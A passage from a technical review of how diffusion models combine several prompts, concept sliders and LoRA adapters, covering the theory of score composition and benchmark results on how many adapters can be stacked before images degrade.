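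This has the same form as the sum in Composable Diffusion, with the baseline in place of the unprompted prediction. The baseline can also be a mixture of values, but then the two concepts must vary independently in it. If old people in the baseline smile less often than young ones, asking for an old person also changes how often people smile, so the difference no longer represents age alone.

Generation uses the scores of noisy images, so Wang and colleagues have to assume causal separability at every noise level, which is a much stronger assumption than separability in clean images. Their result also doesn't guarantee that the two concepts' subspaces are at right angles. If they aren't, concept algebra, which overwrites the part of the score in one concept's subspace, can bring in some of the new prompt's content along with its style, unless both prompts have the same content.

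### Defining a correct composition

A sum of scores defines a distribution over images, but whether it is the right one depends on what the user wanted from each direction. Bradley, Nakkiran and colleagues (2025) formalize this in *Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models*. Suppose each direction $i$ alone produces a distribution $p_i$, and a function $\Pi_i$ extracts the aspect that the user wants from it. A distribution $\hat p$ is a projective composition if, for every $i$, $\Pi_i(x)$ has the same distribution whether $x$ is drawn from $\hat p$ or $p_i$. For an oil painting of a particular dog, the style must be distributed as in oil paintings and the subject as in photographs of the dog.

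In a stack that meets this definition, each attribute varies exactly as it would if its direction were the only one. The definition allows images that none of the separate distributions contain. This is necessary when no training image shows the whole combination. Some sets of directions have many projective compositions, but two directions that require different values of the same feature have none.

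### Attributes with separate coordinates

Bradley and colleagues prove that addition works under a condition they name factorized conditionals. It divides the coordinates of the image into disjoint blocks $M_b, M_1, \dots, M_k$, with one block for each direction and one for everything else. It also involves a background distribution $p_b$, from which the method measures every difference. The condition has three parts:

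- In the background, all the blocks are independent of one another.
- In $p_i$, the block $M_i$ is independent of the other coordinates.
- Outside $M_i$, the distribution $p_i$ is the same as the background.

In other words, a sampler could draw an image from $p_i$ by drawing a background image and overwriting block $M_i$ without looking at the rest. Everything outside the block then cancels in the ratio of $p_i$ to the background, and multiplying the ratios gives

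$$p_b(x)\prod_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p_i(x)}{p_b(x)} = p_b(x_{M_b})\prod_{i=1}^{k} p_i(x_{M_i}).$$

Each block has exactly the distribution that its own direction would give it. Diffusion adds independent noise to every coordinate, so the blocks remain independent at every noise level, and an ordinary sampler using the summed scores produces the right distribution. The theorem holds for any $k$. It also holds if the coordinates must be rotated to reveal the blocks, because rotation doesn't change the distribution of the Gaussian noise. The user doesn't need to know where the blocks are.

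Two handwritten digits side by side come close to this ideal. *OOD Generalization as a Bifurcation Problem* (Doan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested eight pairs of digits that were missing from the training data, with 300 images per pair. The diffusion model got 323 images wrong when it received both digits as one condition, and 171 when the method added separate predictions for the left and right digits. With a flow-matching model, addition reduced the errors from 158 to 99. Even with two nearly separate halves, about 7% of the diffusion model's images and 4% of the flow-matching model's were still wrong.

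### Why right angles are not enough

If the blocks are disjoint, the score differences are orthogonal. Bradley and colleagues point out that orthogonal score differences don't guarantee disjoint blocks, because the background's score must also split into separate blocks.

Perpendicular directions can still interfere with each other when the attributes they control are correlated. Suppose one number measures wrinkles and another measures grey hair. In the background, both have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. One direction adds $(1,0)$ to the score of the clean distribution and another adds $(0,1)$, so the two are perpendicular. Adding a constant vector to a Gaussian's score moves its mean by the covariance matrix times that vector. The first direction alone therefore moves the mean to $(1, 0.8)$, and the second alone moves it to $(0.8, 1)$. Together they move it to $(1.8,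 1.8)$, so each attribute changes 80% more than it would under its own direction alone.

A perfect sampler would reproduce this overshoot exactly. The interference comes from the correlation in the background, which the cosine between the two directions does not measure.

Semantic guidance doesn't meet the condition either. Its threshold can make two edits act on separate components at a particular step, but the theorem requires the blocks to be the same for every image and every noise level. It also requires the background's score to split along those blocks.

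### Up to nine objects

Bradley and colleagues used CLEVR, a synthetic dataset of simple coloured solids on a plain grey surface, to test how much the background matters. They tried to put up to nine objects in one image by adding score differences, one for each location.

In the first experiment, each $p_i$ contained a single object at location $i$, and the background was an empty scene. This worked for several objects, but the images got worse as more were added. Objects can hide or cast shadows on one another, so their blocks of pixels are not fully separate, and this matters more in a crowded scene.

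The second experiment used the same nine distributions but replaced the empty scene with the unconditional distribution, in which one object appears at a random location. The method now failed completely, and asking for many objects often produced none.

A toy calculation by the same team shows why. Let an image be a list of $n$ slots. Condition $i$ puts a 1 in slot $i$ and a 0 in all the others, with a little Gaussian noise, and the unconditional distribution is an equal mixture of these conditions. Combining all $n$ conditions should put a 1 in every slot. But wherever all slots have the same value, every condition has the same probability density as the mixture, so all the ratios are 1 and the composition equals the unconditional distribution at those points. The most probable of those points has $1/n$ in every slot, or about 0.11 with nine slots. If the conditions are instead measured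 from an empty background, the most probable value is 1, as intended.

Most text-to-image methods nevertheless measure differences from an unconditional prediction, often successfully. The third experiment suggests why this can work. Its training scenes contained one to five objects, each $p_i$ had an object at location $i$ plus up to four others at random locations, and the background was again unconditional. The method could now place more than five objects, although artifacts appeared at large numbers. In a cluttered scene, conditioning on one object barely changes the distribution of the rest, so the unconditional distribution is close to a background with independent blocks.

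In the toy version, each of $n$ slots is filled independently with probability $q$. The average squared relative difference between the unconditional distribution and the ideal background is then $(1-q)/(nq)$. At $q = 0.3$, this is 0.26 for nine slots and 0.02 for a hundred. Ordinary photographs contain many things, which may be why the empty prompt is often a good enough background.

### Colours, styles and other shared pixels

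Most attributes don't occupy their own pixels. For these, Bradley and colleagues prove a second theorem. If some smooth, invertible map turns images into features that satisfy the factorized condition, then the composed distribution, computed entirely in pixels, is also correct in terms of those features. This holds because changing variables multiplies every density by the same factor, which cancels in the ratios, so the distribution can be composed without knowing the map. For clean images, this condition is nearly the same as causal separability, with the inverse of $g$ as the map.

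The theorem guarantees that the right distribution exists at zero noise, but it doesn't provide a way to sample from it. Sampling starts at high noise and requires the scores of the composed distribution after noise is added. Noise that is independent across pixels is generally not independent across features unless the map is a rotation, so adding the scores of the separate noisy distributions can produce a different result.

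Colours show the difference between the two theorems. On CLEVR, yellow objects combined successfully with blue, cyan and magenta ones, but not with brown, grey, green or red ones. Red objects combined only with cyan ones. The background is grey, and yellow objects have similar red and green values, so yellow differs from it mainly in the blue channel. Yellow should therefore combine with colours whose blue channel resembles the background's, which are blue, cyan and magenta.

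According to the feature-space theorem, every pair of colours should combine equally well at zero noise, because a linear map can separate any two of them. The pairs that failed must therefore have failed because of sampling. A sampler that takes extra correction steps at each noise level also failed on them. In a simpler test with coloured squares, combining red and yellow produced a single yellow square.

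Sampling is difficult partly because the composed distribution can change abruptly as the noise falls, even when each separate distribution changes smoothly. Bradley and colleagues build an example whose correct composition has four equally likely clusters. With a little noise, nearly all the probability is in two of them, and the sampler barely reaches the other two. When they reduced the overlap between the conditions from 1 to 0.3, the sampler still favoured the same two clusters, but much less. A small overlap may therefore cause only a small error, though no theorem gives the size of that error for real images.

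The results on Stable Diffusion XL are consistent with this theory. Adding scores for "photo of a dog" and "photo, with red hat" gave a dog in a red hat. Adding scores for "photo of a dog" and "photo of a horse" gave an unexpected result, since both prompts control the subject. A model trained on 30 photographs of one dog combined well with a Van Gogh prompt. These are individual sample images, so they illustrate the theory but don't show how often it holds.

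### Whether models learn separate parts

The theorems describe ideal distributions, and a trained network may not have the same structure. *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (Bradley, 2025) studies this in single models that receive several conditions at once. The paper focuses on local conditional scores, in which the score at each pixel depends only on certain other pixels and on the few conditions relevant to it. Bradley proves that, with matching blocks, a conditional distribution has such a score exactly when it splits into independent parts, each with its own condition.

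The experiments used CLEVR models that had to place an object at each location they were given. The models were trained on the same images, but the format of the conditions differed. An automated classifier checked 1,024 images per setting to find the largest number of objects a model could place correctly at least some of the time.

| Form of the condition | Trained on 1 object | Trained on 1–3 objects | Trained on 1–5 objects |
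|---|---|---|---|
| Grid marking every object | 1 | 7 | 10 |
| Grid marking one random object | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| List of every object's coordinates | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Grid marking one random object, with locality built into the network | 5 | 9 | 10 |

The model that went from three training objects to seven had local scores, while the two that failed did not. Locality also appears to help cause success, because building it into one of the failing networks raised its limit from two objects to nine with the same training data. The model trained on single objects improved from one to five, so locality can partly make up for combinations missing from the training data.

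Stable Diffusion XL shows only part of this structure. The score at a pixel depends mostly on nearby pixels, especially at low noise, but each prompt word influences different parts of the image almost equally. Bradley therefore looked for separation in the network's internal activations, using 24 prompts for animals, art styles, foods and accessories, and measured the average change in activations between each prompt and an empty one. The cosine between two such changes was 0.41 to 0.47 within a category and 0.27 to 0.33 between categories. The separation was strongest near the middle of the network and at high noise.

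Prompts from different categories therefore overlap less than prompts from the same category. But the theory requires a cosine of zero for separate features, and 0.3 is well above that. Some of the overlap may come from the comparison with the empty prompt, since any prompt could shift the activations in a common direction. Even a cosine of zero wouldn't prove separation, because passing Bradley's test is necessary but not sufficient.

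### Composing and adding noise in different orders

A diffusion sampler would ideally compose the clean distributions first, add noise to the result, and use the score of that noisy composition. In practice, it adds noise to each distribution separately and then sums the scores. The two orders generally give different results, even if the networks predict each score exactly.

Soiffer, Squires and colleagues (2026), in *Catastrophic Compositional Generation*, work out the difference for Gaussians centred on zero. Let distribution $j$ have variance $v_j$ along an axis and weight $w_j$ in the sum. Multiplying the densities adds their inverse variances, so the correct composition has variance

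$$v_{\text{correct}} = \left(\sum_j \frac{w_j}{v_j}\right)^{-1},$$

and it exists only if the sum is positive. If the weights add up to 1, a deterministic sampler that sums the noisy scores instead produces

$$v_{\text{naive}} = \prod_j v_j^{w_j}.$$

The product appears because the logarithm of the samples' variance changes at every moment by the weighted sum of the changes for the separate distributions. All the samples start as pure noise with variance 1, so the final logarithm is the weighted sum of the separate logarithms.

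Suppose the base distribution has variance 1 and each of $k$ directions alone would reduce the variance to 0.5 along the same axis. Each direction has weight 1 and the base has weight $1-k$, so the weights add up to 1. The correct inverse variance is $(1-k) + 2k = k+1$, so the correct variance is $1/(k+1)$. The sampler produces a variance of $0.5^k$.

| Directions on one axis | Correct variance, 0.5 each | Sampler's variance, 0.5 each | Correct variance, 2 each | Sampler's variance, 2 each |
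|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.25 | none | 4 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.03 | none | 32 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.001 | none | 1,024 |
| 50 | 0.02 | $9 \times 10^{-16}$ | none | $1.1 \times 10^{15}$ |

The sampler's variance is 75% of the correct value with two directions and about 1.1% with ten, at which point the samples barely vary along that axis.

If each direction on its own would instead increase the variance to 2, the correct inverse variance for $k$ directions is $(1-k) + k/2 = 1 - k/2$. No valid composition exists for two or more directions. At $k = 2$ the inverse variance is zero, which would require a uniform distribution over an infinite line, and for larger $k$ it is negative. The sampler still returns samples without any warning, but their variance is $2^k$, so as $k$ grows they soon lie far outside what the model has learned.

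The two formulas agree when each direction changes a different axis. If direction $i$ changes only axis $i$, its distribution has the new variance $v$ on that axis, while the base and the other directions all have variance 1. Their weights cancel, so both formulas give $v$, however many directions the stack contains.

The mismatch appears even at a single noise level. For example, composing two directions with variance 0.5 over a base with variance 1 gives a variance of $1/3$. Adding noise, which here halves the existing variance and then adds 0.5, raises this to 0.67. Adding noise first raises each direction's variance to 0.75 and leaves the base at 1, and composing these gives 0.60. At each step, the sampler therefore follows scores for a distribution that is slightly too narrow.

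Directions that move the mean of a Gaussian without changing its covariance don't have this problem. Composing them and then adding noise gives the same result as adding noise first, even when the directions lie on the same axis. In these examples, the mismatch comes entirely from changes in spread. Real prompts usually change both the mean and the spread. For example, asking for an old person raises the average age and narrows the range of ages.

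A single strong direction has the same problem. Classifier-free guidance with $s = 2$ counts the same difference twice, which is the case $k = 2$ in the table. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proves that averaging the scores of several centred Gaussians has the same mismatch at every noise level above zero unless all the variances are equal. The paper concludes that guidance, too, only approximates its target distribution.

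An exact formula for what the sum omits comes from Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CFGComposer*. Their subject is generating human movement from speech and text, but the algebra doesn't depend on the kind of data. For two conditions and a noisy sample $z$,

$$s(c_1,c_2) = s(c_1) + s(c_2) - s(\varnothing) + \nabla_z \log\frac{p(z \mid c_1,c_2)\,p(z)}{p(z \mid c_1)\,p(z \mid c_2)},$$

where $\varnothing$ stands for no condition. The last term is zero if the two conditions are independent of each other given $z$. Composable Diffusion assumes this independence for the clean image, where it can be quite reasonable. A clear portrait shows whether the sitter is old and whether they wear glasses, so knowing one adds nothing to what the picture already reveals about the other. Under heavy noise, neither is visible. If old people in the training data wear glasses more often, the word "old" then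 makes glasses more likely, and the two conditions are no longer independent. The sum is therefore least reliable in the early steps, which decide the layout.

### When the scores themselves are wrong

The results so far assume exact scores. Trained networks estimate scores with some error, and Soiffer and colleagues argue that this error can do more damage than the mismatch with noise. They separate two sources of error. Sampling error is the difference between what the sampler produces and the correct composition of the network's own distributions. Score-estimation error is the difference between that composition and the composition of the true distributions.

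A network learns its scores from training images, so its estimates should be best where such images are common. If a composition lies where every separate distribution has few examples, the sampler relies on scores the network has barely learned. Large stacks are likely to end up there. If ten independent attributes each appear in 30% of images, all ten appear together in about six images per million. A network with local scores may still cope, because it was trained on each part separately, but ordinary training does not guarantee locality.

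To measure the two errors, Soiffer and colleagues used two-dimensional Gaussians, for which they could also calculate the exact scores. They varied whether the two directions acted on separate axes and whether the combined target lay within the training distributions. They also tested Feynman-Kac correction, which Skreta and colleagues introduced in 2025 to reduce sampling error. This method generates a group of samples together, known as particles. At each step it gives every particle a weight based on

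$$\sum_j w_j \|s_j\|^2 - \Big\|\sum_j w_j s_j\Big\|^2,$$

where $s_j$ is the score of distribution $j$. It then copies particles with high weights and drops those with low ones. With exact scores and enough particles, this steers the group towards the correct composition.

The results below are distances from the target distribution, averaged over 30 runs, so lower is better. The learned scores come from networks trained on 10,000 samples.

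| Directions and target | Learned scores, uncorrected | Learned scores, 16 particles | Exact scores, uncorrected | Exact scores, 16 particles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate axes, within training data | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Overlapping, within training data | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Separate axes, outside training data | 0.39 | 1.97 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Overlapping, outside training data | 0.85 | 2.01 | 0.64 | 0.10 |

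Correction worked as intended when the directions overlapped and the target lay within the training data. Outside the training data, it made the learned models much worse. With separate axes, it increased the error fivefold, although there was no sampling error to correct. Soiffer and colleagues prove that the expression above is zero for factorized conditionals. With learned scores, the expression differs from zero only because of the network's errors, so the correction selects particles according to those errors.

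However, score-estimation error isn't always the main source of error. In the last row, exact scores without correction still leave a distance of 0.64, against 0.85 with learned scores, so most of the uncorrected error seems to come from sampling. The available correction requires more accurate scores than the network can provide. On mixtures of Gaussians outside the training data, it still reduced the distance from 3.96 to 2.17 with 16 particles, but only to 2.67 with 256.

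The same study also tested images of rooms. A couch and a framed painting usually occupy different areas, so they are close to factorized, while a couch and a coffee table have to share the same floor space. When the training data contained plenty of rooms with both objects, the uncorrected method usually produced both the couch and the painting but often failed to produce both the couch and the table. Correction with 16 particles fixed both cases.

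The researchers then made 95% of the base images empty rooms, so that fewer than 2% showed both objects. The couch and painting now appeared together only occasionally, and correction mainly added distortion. The couch and table never appeared together in the samples shown, and the distortion was severe. The room experiments provide only sample images, not counts, but the results follow the same pattern as the Gaussian measurements.

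Soiffer and colleagues conjecture that, in some such settings, no change to the sampling procedure can efficiently produce the right images from an ordinary conditional diffusion model. They don't prove the conjecture, and it doesn't cover models trained for composition.

### From scores to slider weights

These theorems apply most directly to methods that add noise predictions. Concept sliders add changes to weights instead. Bradley and colleagues mention adding LoRA adapters only as an analogy, and note that it typically requires the concepts to be approximately orthogonal in some sense.

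Still, each slider learns to reproduce a sum of noise predictions. If a stack added the sliders' effects on the prediction exactly, and each attribute had a separate block of coordinates, each block would go through denoising independently of the others. The stack would then change every attribute just as that attribute's slider does alone, even at strengths where a single slider misses its target distribution, because each slider's error would stay in its own block. If the attributes overlapped, the stack would have the same problems as summed scores, including the mismatch with noise.

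A real stack differs from this ideal because of the extra terms that appear when several sliders are on at once. Write $\hat\varepsilon(W)$ for the noise prediction with weights $W$, and $D_i = B_iA_i$ for the weight change of slider $i$. Then

$$\hat\varepsilon\Big(W_0 + \sum_i \alpha_i D_i\Big) = \hat\varepsilon(W_0) + \sum_i\left[\hat\varepsilon(W_0 + \alpha_i D_i) - \hat\varepsilon(W_0)\right] + R.$$

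The remainder $R$ collects those extra terms. It is small for weak sliders, but it can be as large as the edits themselves at larger strengths or with many sliders. None of these theorems bounds its effect on the image.

A user can measure $R$ by giving the network the same noisy image with no sliders, with each slider alone and with the whole stack. If $R$ is small at every step, the score theory is a reasonable guide to how the stack behaves. If it is large, the sliders may still interfere even when their attributes are separate and each slider is accurate alone.

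Sliders may also combine worse because they are trained separately. When Soiffer and colleagues replaced their single conditional network with a separate network for each distribution, the separate networks learned their distributions equally well but mostly combined worse. For separate axes outside the training data, the uncorrected distance rose from 0.39 to 0.76. The effect could be smaller for sliders, which have more in common than those networks did because they all start from the same frozen model.

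## Demonstrations and benchmarks with many adapters

No theorem limits how many adapters can be combined in one model, so any limit has to be found by experiment. Existing experiments range from an image made with fifty sliders to tests in which only two adapters degrade each other's results. Much of the disagreement arises because the experiments use different kinds of adapter and measure different things.

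### Fifty sliders in one image

In the 2023 preprint of *Concept Sliders*, Gandikota and colleagues write that "over 50 unique sliders can be composed without degrading output quality." Their evidence is a figure with several rows of images, each adding more sliders from left to right, up to fifty at once. Two sequences in the appendix start from a plain Stable Diffusion XL image and add ten sliders one by one.

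The figure does show an advantage over prompting, since a stack of sliders can carry more instructions than a prompt can. Stable Diffusion XL accepts prompts of up to 77 tokens, and the prompts used to train the fifty sliders total far more than that.

All of the preprint's measurements are of single sliders. For example, the team measured CLIP score change and LPIPS for 15 sliders at 12 strengths. They didn't score the quality of any combination of sliders or count how many of the fifty attributes appeared. Gandikota and colleagues list slider compositions among their demonstrations in the abstract of the 2024 ECCV version, but they don't give the number of sliders or any measurement there.

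The preprint doesn't explain how the team chose the example images, so readers can't tell how often combining fifty sliders fails. It also doesn't give the slider strengths, and an image could stay coherent just because the sliders were too weak to change it much.

It is also unclear whether the early edits survive. The last image can look good even if the thirtieth slider removes a beard that the third one added. Some sliders may also overlap. For example, sliders for "realistic details" and for repairing distortions could change an image in much the same way, so fifty adapters would control fewer than fifty attributes. One could check by removing each slider from the full stack in turn and seeing whether its attribute disappears, which takes fifty extra images for each starting noise.

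Combining many sliders may change other attributes even if image quality holds up, since a portrait can be photorealistic and still show the wrong person. The age slider changes a person's apparent race or gender in 10% of images. If ten sliders each did so independently at that rate, 65% of images would contain at least one such change, and with fifty sliders more than 99% would. The real figure should be lower, because sliders for weather or furniture presumably change race or gender much less often.

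Quality is hard to measure even for one slider. Raters preferred images made with the repair slider in about 80% of pairs. But FID, a standard score that compares the statistics of generated and real images, improved when the team moved the slider the other way, which made the distortions worse.

### Sliders three at a time

*SliderSpace* (Gandikota, Wu and colleagues, 2025) addresses the overlap between sliders. Its method discovers the sliders, so the user doesn't have to name them. It generates about 5,000 images from one prompt, such as "picture of a monster", and converts them to CLIP embeddings. It then computes the principal components, which are the perpendicular directions along which the embeddings vary most, and trains one LoRA adapter per component, so that switching the adapter on moves an image's embedding in that direction.

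Perpendicular targets should keep two sliders from learning the same thing. However, the targets are perpendicular only in CLIP's embedding space, and the training objective still measures each slider's effect alone, as it does for ordinary concept sliders.

SliderSpace tests three sliders per image, chosen at random from 32. The 2,500 images generated for each concept were more varied than the base model's and matched the prompt about as well. A second test, on art styles, also used three sliders at a time, from a set of 64. These results are good evidence that random triples usually give usable images, but weaker evidence about whether sliders interfere with one another, because distorted effects would also make the images more varied.

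In *FreeSliders*, Ezra and colleagues compose three concepts by joining the concepts' prompts and computing one difference between two longer prompts, instead of adding three separate differences. The model then combines the concepts as it does with any long prompt. Extra concepts need no extra passes, but a single strength controls all three, and the joined prompts count towards the text encoder's length limit, which a stack of trained sliders avoids. The result therefore provides little evidence about how many separate directions a model can handle at once.

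### ComposLoRA: two to five adapters

*Multi-LoRA Composition for Image Generation* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2024) introduced ComposLoRA, a test set for scoring results as the number of combined adapters varies. It contains 22 publicly shared adapters, 11 for realistic images and 11 for anime. Each set of 11 has three adapters for characters and two each for clothing, styles, backgrounds and objects.

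Every combination includes exactly one character adapter and at most one adapter from each of the other four categories. This gives 48 sets of two adapters, 144 of three, 192 of four and 96 of five.

The team compared three ways of combining adapters on Stable Diffusion 1.5:

- **Merging** adds all the weight changes, just as a stack of sliders does.
- **Switching** activates one adapter at a time and moves to the next every five denoising steps.
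- **Averaging** runs the model separately with each adapter and takes the mean of the guided predictions.

If $\hat\varepsilon_i$ is the prediction with only adapter $i$ active, averaging $k$ adapters gives

$$\tilde\varepsilon = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big(\hat\varepsilon_i(z) + s\,[\hat\varepsilon_i(z,y) - \hat\varepsilon_i(z)]\Big).$$

Switching and averaging activate only one adapter per pass, so they don't produce the extra terms that merging does. However, both weaken each adapter's effect. With five adapters and 100 steps, switching gives each adapter 20 steps. Averaging uses every adapter at every step, but a change made by only one of the five has a fifth of its strength. With $k$ adapters, averaging also takes $k$ times as much computation.

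GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images, scored the results from 0 to 10. The average was above 8.5 for two adapters and around 6 for five. Part of this decline comes from the scoring rules. GPT-4V deducted three points for each missing or incorrect element and one for each incorrect feature, and a set of five has more elements to get wrong. If each element lost 0.75 points on average, regardless of how many there were, two elements would score 8.5 and five would score 6.25.

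Comparing the two methods gives better evidence of interference. Switching scored 0.04 points higher than merging with two adapters and 1.32 points higher with five. Both methods had to produce the same elements, so having more elements to produce can't explain why the gap grew.

Zhong and colleagues also report composition quality scores for a faster setting with eight or nine denoising steps. The last two columns below show the points lost divided by the number of adapters.

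| Method | 2 adapters | 3 adapters | 4 adapters | Points lost per adapter, 2 adapters | Points lost per adapter, 4 adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | 7.52 | 5.16 | 3.49 | 1.24 | 1.63 |
| Switching | 8.08 | 6.39 | 5.08 | 0.96 | 1.23 |
| Averaging | 8.13 | 6.07 | 4.53 | 0.94 | 1.37 |

All three methods lose more per adapter in the larger sets. The loss per adapter rises mostly between two and three adapters and hardly changes from three to four. The fast setting is harder in general. With the full number of steps, averaging scored 6.56 for five adapters, compared with 4.53 for four in the fast setting.

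Two graduate students rated 120 images from 1 to 5 and also put merging last. It scored 3.14 for composition, compared with 3.91 for switching and 3.78 for averaging. GPT-4V's scores correlated only moderately with theirs, at about 0.45, and the order of the images affected its results. Switching beat merging on composition in 60% of comparisons when the merged image came first, but in 51% when it came second. The team averaged the results over both orders.

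Adapter order also mattered for switching. Starting with the character worked best, while starting with the style was slightly worse than a random order, probably because the first adapter influences the layout.

### Why the successors disagree

Later studies on ComposLoRA often report CLIPScore, which uses CLIP to measure how similar an image is to its prompt. Zhong and colleagues had found almost no correlation (−0.006) between CLIPScore and their raters' judgments of composition. *LoRAtorio* (Foteinopoulou, Budvytis and Liwicki, 2025) illustrates this problem because its results include the base model, given the same prompts but no adapters.

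| Model and method | 2 adapters | 3 adapters | 4 adapters | 5 adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, no adapters | 35.0 | 34.9 | 34.4 | 33.8 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, merging | 33.7 | 34.1 | 33.4 | 32.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, switching | 35.4 | 35.1 | 34.5 | 33.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, averaging | 35.1 | 34.1 | 34.8 | 32.6 |
| FLUX.1-dev, no adapters | 33.1 | 35.0 | 37.0 | 38.6 |
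| FLUX.1-dev, merging | 33.7 | 35.1 | 35.8 | 36.6 |

On Stable Diffusion 1.5 with no adapters loaded, the score is 1.2 points lower for five-adapter prompts than for two-adapter prompts, because the prompts get longer and harder to follow. With merged adapters, the score falls by 1.4 points, so interference between adapters can explain little of the decline on this measure.

On FLUX, CLIPScores rise with the number of adapters, but merging goes from 0.6 points ahead of the bare model with two adapters to 2.0 points behind with five. A newer model can therefore follow longer prompts and still lose more from merging as adapters are added. However, CLIPScore doesn't measure whether the adapters worked. An image can score well on a prompt that mentions short red hair and blue eyes without showing the particular actress the adapter depicts.

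LoRAtorio runs the model with each adapter separately and compares each prediction with the base model's, patch by patch. It gives an adapter more weight in patches where its prediction differs more from the base model's. LoRAtorio's score on Stable Diffusion 1.5 rises from 35.2 with two adapters to 36.6 with five. Human raters gave its images 7.64 out of 10 for integrating the elements, close to the 7.57 they gave switching. They rated merging (6.83) above averaging (6.46), whereas Zhong and colleagues' two raters had put averaging above merging.

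*Training-Free Multi-Concept LoRA Composition with Prompt-Aware Weighting* (Tsoumplekas, Bounareli and Argyriou, 2026) uses a more direct test, which cuts each element out of the generated image with a segmentation model and compares it with reference pictures of that element. On the realistic half of ComposLoRA, the average DINO similarity for switching fell from 53.8 with two adapters to 47.5 with five, while its text-based CLIP score rose from 34.9 to 37.5. Foteinopoulou and colleagues, who also included anime images, had found that the CLIP score fell. The direction of the trend therefore depends on the measure and the test images.

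The average over elements can fall as the set grows, even if no adapter harms another, because backgrounds and styles are harder to match than the character. The character makes up half of the average in a set of two but only a fifth in a set of five.

Face similarity avoids this, because every set has exactly one character. Tsoumplekas and colleagues measured it with ArcFace, a face-recognition network. The character adapter alone scored 55.1. Their improved version of switching gives more steps to the adapters whose trigger words matter most in the prompt and reserves the last five steps for the character. It scored 53.6 with two adapters and 52.7 with five, while plain averaging fell from 55.8 to 50.7 over the same range. Adding four other adapters can thus reduce a character's face similarity only slightly, at least when only one adapter is active at a time. The study didn't include merging.

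### Several characters in one picture

In *SDO*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested two to five character adapters merged in one model, whereas ComposLoRA does not test more than one character at a time. They used two pools of five cartoon characters each, and measured how closely each face matched its references and what share of the intended characters were still recognisable.

| Characters merged | First pool, FLUX | Flintstones pool, FLUX | First pool, Stable Diffusion XL |
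|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61, all recognised | 0.73, all recognised | 0.50, all recognised |
| 3 | 0.54, all recognised | 0.74, all recognised | 0.50, all recognised |
| 4 | 0.56, all recognised | 0.69, all recognised | 0.48, 75% recognised |
| 5 | 0.48, 60% recognised | 0.64, all recognised | 0.37, 60% recognised |

The same number of adapters can work for one cast and model but fail for another. However, a pool of five characters allows only one set of five, so each result in the last row depends on a single cast.

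Wang and colleagues suggest that the characters interfere partly because their adapters write to overlapping directions in the same layers. Their SDO method trains a network to rewrite the adapters so that they overlap less. All five characters remained recognisable in all three settings with this method. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the training is also meant to preserve each adapter's original effect, and the rewriting could help in other ways.

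### One adapter per image layer

*LILAC* (Lupaşcu, Ripa and colleagues, 2026) avoids combining weights by building the picture one subject at a time. In the main version, the model first generates a scene with placeholder people. It then replaces one placeholder per pass, with only that subject's adapter active and the rest of the scene as context. A second version uses LaDe, a model that generates transparent layers, and places each subject on its own layer.

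The team counted a subject as preserved if its face was similar enough to the reference photos. The main version preserved 86% of subjects and the LaDe version 88%. Orthogonal Adaptation, an earlier method that trains adapters to be perpendicular and then merges them, preserved none on the same image model with three subjects. This result exaggerates the difference because the merged faces had an average similarity of 0.29, just below the cutoff of 0.32.

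A fairer comparison used identical adapters, averaged over all random seeds and included the characters that the main test had screened out. A single subject was preserved 94% of the time. With three subjects, LILAC preserved 50%, ordinary merging 43% and perpendicular merging 36%. LILAC still came first, but by a much smaller margin than in the main test, and all three methods fell well below the single-subject rate.

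These experiments also test two obvious remedies for the problems with merging: making the adapters perpendicular and reducing their strength. Lupaşcu and colleagues found that independently trained adapters overlapped about five times as much as random ones, but removing the overlap didn't help at any adapter rank they compared. Reducing the strength can prevent collapse, but it doesn't determine which face belongs to which person, and merging three subjects never preserved more than 31% of them across strengths from 0.25 to 2.

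The CLIP similarity between each merged subject and its reference pictures fell from 0.81 with two subjects to 0.73 with three and 0.69 with four. LILAC's scores on this measure stayed between 0.71 and 0.75 from one subject to four, although its face results became less consistent. Each subject adds a pass of about 33 seconds, and four subjects take 165 seconds.

Layering works best when subjects are spaced apart, and works poorly when they touch or partly hide one another. Most of the test scenes were wide pictures with people side by side. The method can add sunglasses as a separate object, but age and painting style can't be separated into layers, so it offers little help with most stacks of attribute sliders.

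### Why characters and sliders conflict differently

A slider learns a contrast, whereas a character adapter learns to reproduce a set of pictures, so it can pick up their lighting and backgrounds along with the character's face, hair and clothes. Foteinopoulou and colleagues found that specialised adapters shift the model's prediction even without a prompt, with especially large shifts for characters and some styles. Several such adapters can therefore pull an image in different directions before the prompt has any effect.

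Adapters for two characters also interfere with each other because they change the same features, whereas attributes such as "older" and "smiling" can both apply to one face. The model has to apply each character adapter to a different part of the image, but summing their weights doesn't specify which part. *Contrastive Test-Time Composition of Multiple LoRA Models for Image Generation* (2024) gives an example in which adapters for a particular cat and a particular penguin produced two cats or two penguins, none of them resembling the originals. Sliders have a milder version of this problem, since an age slider may age everyone in a group portrait.

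Styles conflict differently because each one can affect the whole picture, so two opposing styles can't occupy separate regions as two characters can. ComposLoRA avoids such cases by allowing only one style per set. *Cached Multi-Lora Composition for Multi-Concept Image Generation* (2025) traces some conflicts to differences in spatial frequency. Some adapters add more fine detail than others, so their textures can clash even when their subjects are compatible.

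Users can also turn down a large stack of sliders and still get part of each edit, which is rarely an option with character adapters. An age slider at half its usual strength makes a person somewhat older, which may be what the user wants, but a character adapter at half strength may produce someone who only vaguely resembles the character. Failures are also easier to miss with sliders, because few people would notice one missing edit among fifty subtle ones, while a wrong face is obvious.

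### Is there a maximum number?

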